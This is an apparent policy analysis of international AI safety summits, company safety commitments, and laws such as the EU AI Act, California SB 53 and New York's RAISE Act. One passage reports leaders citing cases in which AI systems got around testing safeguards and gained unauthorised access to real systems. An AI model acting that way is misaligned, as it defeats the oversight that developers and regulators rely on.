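Some criticism of the New Delhi summit had little to do with frontier risks. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) welcomes the language tests as an answer to a concrete problem. It objects to the commitment on usage data because the commitment treats the spread of AI as inevitable and leaves governments to measure and manage the effects afterwards. It also reports that Amnesty International criticised the summit for producing no enforceable measures against harmful uses such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

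### The four declarations compared

Singh and colleagues tabulate how often each summit declaration mentions "AI safety" and how many endorsers it had. Two of their endorser counts need correcting. They give 92 countries for New Delhi, plus the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), but the Indian ministry's list has 92 entries in total, of which 90 are countries. They give nine countries for Seoul, but the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten.

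The Paris figure is less certain. The list Canada published has 58 countries, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), dated two days after the summit, gives 61. More governments may have joined after the first list was published.

Singh and colleagues' word counts match the number of times "safe" appears in any form, including "safety". The Seoul count reaches 14 only if it includes the title and the word "safeguards". The exact phrase "AI safety" appears much less often.

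| Summit declaration | Endorsers | References to "AI safety" (Singh and colleagues) | Exact phrase in the body text | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 15 | 4 | Did not yet exist |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | 7 | Noted |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (first list) | 6 | 2 | Noted |
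| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | 0 | 0 | Not mentioned |

Singh and colleagues' figures suggest a steady decline from Bletchley, but the exact phrase peaks at Seoul, in a much shorter text than Bletchley's, and then falls. Both counts reach zero at New Delhi, which is hard to attribute to chance, since one of that summit's working groups had "Safe" in its name.

Counting uses of the word "safety" can show that the vocabulary changed, but it is a poor measure of what governments were prepared to do. Leaders at Seoul used the word freely but gave nobody the job of supervising the companies. At Paris, both uses of the exact phrase "AI safety" are in the sentence praising the earlier summits. Governments can also address the same dangers under the name of security, as the renamed British institute does. The New Delhi declaration, however, omits the substance as well as the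 word, with no mention of frontier models, weapons or human oversight.

### Broadening or retreat

Singh and colleagues see the change mainly as a correction. They argue that bringing AI to more people and improving development are legitimate aims for international cooperation, "not secondary concerns to be addressed after the questions of safety". Rules that the leading developers' home countries write for themselves could entrench those countries' advantage. Brookings similarly links the shift to a fear in much of the world that high costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut people out. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told TIME that she liked the summit's focus on welfare and happiness, and that no credible summit in the West would have chosen such a tagline.

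Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, saw a retreat. He told Fortune that people at the summit had talked privately about loss of control, child safety and other risks "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks never reached the official outcome. Sam Altman of OpenAI also raised risks on the main stage, saying that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warning of a global totalitarian regime. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful than Brakel and saw the existence of any company commitments as a possible first step towards binding agreements.

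The summits were justified in adding subjects to the agenda, but not in dropping the review of promises that companies had already made, which would have taken a few paragraphs. Earlier summits did give access less attention, although leaders at Seoul had already called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". A government with no frontier developer of its own also has good reason to care more about whether AI works in its languages than about the details of OpenAI's thresholds.

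A better defence of the omission, though the evidence for it is weak, is that a declaration with more about safety might have attracted fewer endorsers, perhaps not including the United States. The American objections reported at Paris were to other parts of that summit's declaration, which 58 countries endorsed with the Seoul commitments in it.

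## Whether summits can produce binding commitments

A commitment is binding if the law imposes it, somebody is entitled to check whether the company has kept it, and a breach has consequences. The Seoul commitments meet none of these conditions. The companies call their promises voluntary, and AGORA lists the text as "not yet enacted". Paragraph VII comes closest to giving someone the right to check, because in it companies agree to share confidential details with their home governments "as appropriate". But that wording doesn't let a government demand anything, and a company that shares nothing faces no penalty.

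A voluntary promise can still have indirect legal effects. The US Federal Trade Commission has for years taken action against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, on the ground that they had deceived their customers. It could in principle do the same to a company that broke its published safety framework. There is no known case against a Seoul signatory, and the vaguer a framework is, the harder it would be to show that the company had misled anyone.

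The three elements can also occur separately. A government can arrange for inspectors without making anything compulsory, or require a company to follow rules the company writes itself. Both have happened since Seoul, mostly outside the summits.

### The case that summits cannot do it

Sceptics point out that fourteen of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States or China, so rules that bind the leading developers seem to need the consent of those two governments. The American government has refused. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that the United States would "totally" reject global governance of AI. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that governments without a frontier developer have little leverage. Each host also resets the agenda, so a promise made at one summit may never come up at the next.

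Kratsios's rejection of global governance rules out a treaty for now, but it leaves room for American law. According to Brookings, he called regulatory frameworks a "necessity" in the same speech and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

The premise about leverage is weaker, because a government can regulate a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market. The European Union already regulates American developers on that basis. CeSIA, a French think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI, makes the related point in its newsletter on the New Delhi summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, that an American veto does not prevent other countries from moving forward.

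In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calling for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. A day later the number of countries was 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leaders also asked members of the United Nations to "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

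The proposed institution would be the checker that Seoul lacked, but the Finnish list supports the sceptics. It included none of the four countries that had hosted a summit in the series, and Canada and the United Arab Emirates were the only home countries of Seoul signatories on it. Even if the institution were created, a threshold crossing would lead to a meeting of governments, and the statement does not mention any power to stop a company.

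The sceptics are also right that influence over where a model is sold does not extend to how it is developed. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its market, but it would struggle to stop a company in California from training the model and using it internally. Only the company's home government could easily enforce the part of the halt clause that deals with development.

### Does each host reset the agenda?

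The summits' record mostly supports the view that they cannot produce binding commitments. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for Paris, but that did not happen. RUSI recounts that people who worked on AI safety arrived in Paris expecting the Bletchley process to remain important even if priorities shifted. Vice President Vance told them, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." At New Delhi, the Seoul commitments were not mentioned.

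The *International AI Safety Report* and the international network of state testing institutes survived every change of host. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published the report before Paris and again before New Delhi. The network continued too, although it and its British and American members changed their names. Both had staff whose job was to continue the work. Nobody had that job for the Seoul commitments, which may explain their disappearance better than the preferences of the French and Indian hosts do.

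France also fits the theory poorly. In February 2025 it hosted the summit that moved away from severe risks, and in November 2026 the same president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered political leaders and AI executives to discuss almost nothing but those risks. Events seem to have mattered more than the host. The leaders who signed the September statement referred to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A government that changed its mind because of an incident could change it back once attention fades, which is a reason to put promises into law while the interest lasts.

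### Voluntary promises as a first step

Stuart Russell's hope that company commitments might lead to binding agreements depends on two assumptions. One is that companies and governments learn from voluntary promises which rules are workable. The other is that reluctant governments will join a nonbinding agreement first and accept a binding one later.

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York now require or encourage developers to do much of what companies promised at Seoul, including writing a safety framework and setting risk thresholds. This is decent evidence that summit commitments can later become binding, but the summits may not deserve the credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before Seoul, and lawmakers could have copied those. The main effect of the Seoul commitments was probably to spread the practice to other companies.

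The evidence for the second assumption is thinner. It is mainly the American endorsement at New Delhi, which Brookings sees as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation. India seems to have won the endorsement with a text that was politically easier for Washington and required nothing of it. Removing obligations doesn't fully explain the endorsement, because the Paris declaration contained hardly any, and the reported American objections were to other parts of that declaration. The endorsement is therefore a poor guide to how the United States would respond to a text with real obligations.

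The companies' leaders, at least in public, are asking for more than governments have offered. CeSIA's newsletter collects statements they made around the time of the New Delhi summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a minimum set of shared international standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the idea of a global treaty that included China, and said he did not find it utopian. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies pleaded with the United Nations in September 2026 to set controls on the technology.

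Companies' appeals for a treaty weaken the claim that industry is the main obstacle to one, but a company risks little by asking for a treaty that is years away. How it responds to rules that could apply to its next model is a better test of its sincerity.

Carnegie India has proposed an international body to audit models. The usual precedent is the IAEA, which writes safety standards and sends inspectors, and CeSIA argues that some of its methods could work for data centres. But IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in. An auditor of AI models would need similar agreements with the United States and China, so the proposal does not overcome the American refusal. The body would be more useful to countries that want to check the models they import, provided developers had to cooperate in order to sell there.

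The United Nations has started its own process, holding its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. There the Swiss minister Albert Rösti argued that governance must put people at the centre (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose duties on companies. Its main advantage over the summits is that it belongs to a standing organisation, so it depends less on whichever country volunteers to host.

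### Laws that already bind

The strongest obligations on frontier developers have come from legislatures. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make some of the companies' Seoul promises legally binding. Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. All three laws cover developers based partly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models.

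| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU; the law presumes such risk above 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on similar criteria |
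| What they must produce | Under the code, a framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where these help to limit risk | A public framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | A public framework, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator |
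| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

European law comes closest to the halt clause. Developers that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission how else it meets the Act's duty to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The public learns less under this system than under California's, because most of the documents go to the regulator.

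California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though it does not require anyone to halt. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, so a company that released a model in breach of its own framework would be breaking the law. But the company still writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral promise to pause would probably have been lawful on those terms. The Seoul commitments similarly said that a company's approach "may evolve", but in California an official can punish a company that changes its framework without disclosing it.

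The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed on a version that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The American penalties are small. California's framework duty begins at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that and a far smaller share of what the largest developers earn. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may well deter developers more than the fines do. Congress could also override the state laws by enacting the national framework that Kratsios mentioned.

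These laws have two larger gaps: they do little about developers that stay out of the European and American markets, which could include some of the Chinese signatories, and they set no agreed threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This gives companies a common measure of harm, but each company still decides which capabilities would make a model that dangerous. The EU code also lets companies define their own levels of risk.

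The companies' thresholds differ widely. For AI that speeds up progress, OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold, according to a Manifund crowdfunding pitch for CeSIA's work. A model that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. One legislature could set common thresholds for the companies within its reach, but only several governments acting together could set them for all twenty signatories, a task ministers took on at Seoul.

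### The White House Accord

Outside the summits, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Five of the six had signed the Seoul commitments, and SpaceX owns xAI, another signatory.

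This is an advance on the Seoul text, which does not require any outside check. But the auditors will have an awkward start, because the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will hire their own AI auditors, as they do their financial auditors, but financial auditors work under laws that punish false accounts. A company that dismissed its AI auditor would break a promise to the president but no law. Having to break that promise might be a strong deterrent while the president cares about the subject, but a later president could ignore the accord.

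Through the accord, an American administration that rejects global governance has obtained outside checks that no summit secured. This also complicates the argument that American opposition makes progress impossible. However, other governments have no evident right to see the auditors' findings.

### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting was not part of the summit series. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries include the United Kingdom, which had refused to endorse the 2025 Paris summit's declaration. Five of the companies had also signed at Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI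 firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list.

The signatories credit the Seoul commitments with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation. They also name the severe risks that had dropped out of the New Delhi declaration, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

In the Paris Call, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down any model operations "within their control", both during training and during in-house use. The halt clause agreed at Seoul set out when companies would have to stop, but the Paris Call sets no condition under which they would have to use these mechanisms. A company could therefore keep this promise by installing a working off switch, even if it left a model running after the model had crossed every threshold in the company's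 own framework.

The new promise is clearer in one respect, because it expressly covers internal use, where a company might run a powerful model long before the public hears of it. But the words "within their control" create a large exception, because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded. This matters for signatories such as Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models. Developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from such models but promise no particular remedy.

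Other parts of the Paris Call are stronger than anything in the Seoul text. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Where an authority has set no standards, however, companies have nothing to comply with. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The developers promise to support outside evaluation of their own models, but they twice add that it must be "appropriate", and they want it to be consistent with existing practices.

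Stanciuc reports CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth. That seems fair, because the signatories set no deadline or penalty and gave no new powers to the authorities they mention. They did commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which could eventually include shared thresholds, but the text contains none. By June 2026, Mistral had still not published the framework it had promised at Seoul. With no consequences for that failure, it was free to sign the Paris Call five months later and make new promises about openness and risk management.

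Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and their absence matters as much as the wording. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The United States had endorsed the undemanding text at New Delhi but did not endorse this one, which mentions strict compliance and official oversight. Its reasons are not known, but its decision makes it harder to see New Delhi as the start of a gradual American move towards binding rules.

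### What Geneva could do

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its government outlined its plans in broad terms in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). After the New Delhi summit, CeSIA reported that the Swiss wanted to return to governance.

By the Geneva summit, the Commission's power to fine frontier developers will have been in force for more than ten months and New York's law for nearly six, and the auditors under the White House Accord should have begun work. Governments in Geneva could therefore compare what regulators and auditors have found, whereas those in Paris had only the companies' own documents. They could also take up the shared thresholds again, now that there are laws that could apply them. Without a treaty, EU regulators could use an agreed threshold when judging whether a company's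 own limits were adequate, and California could write it into its law.

It is unclear whether Switzerland will propose anything of the kind. Switzerland was not listed on the September statement or the Paris Call.
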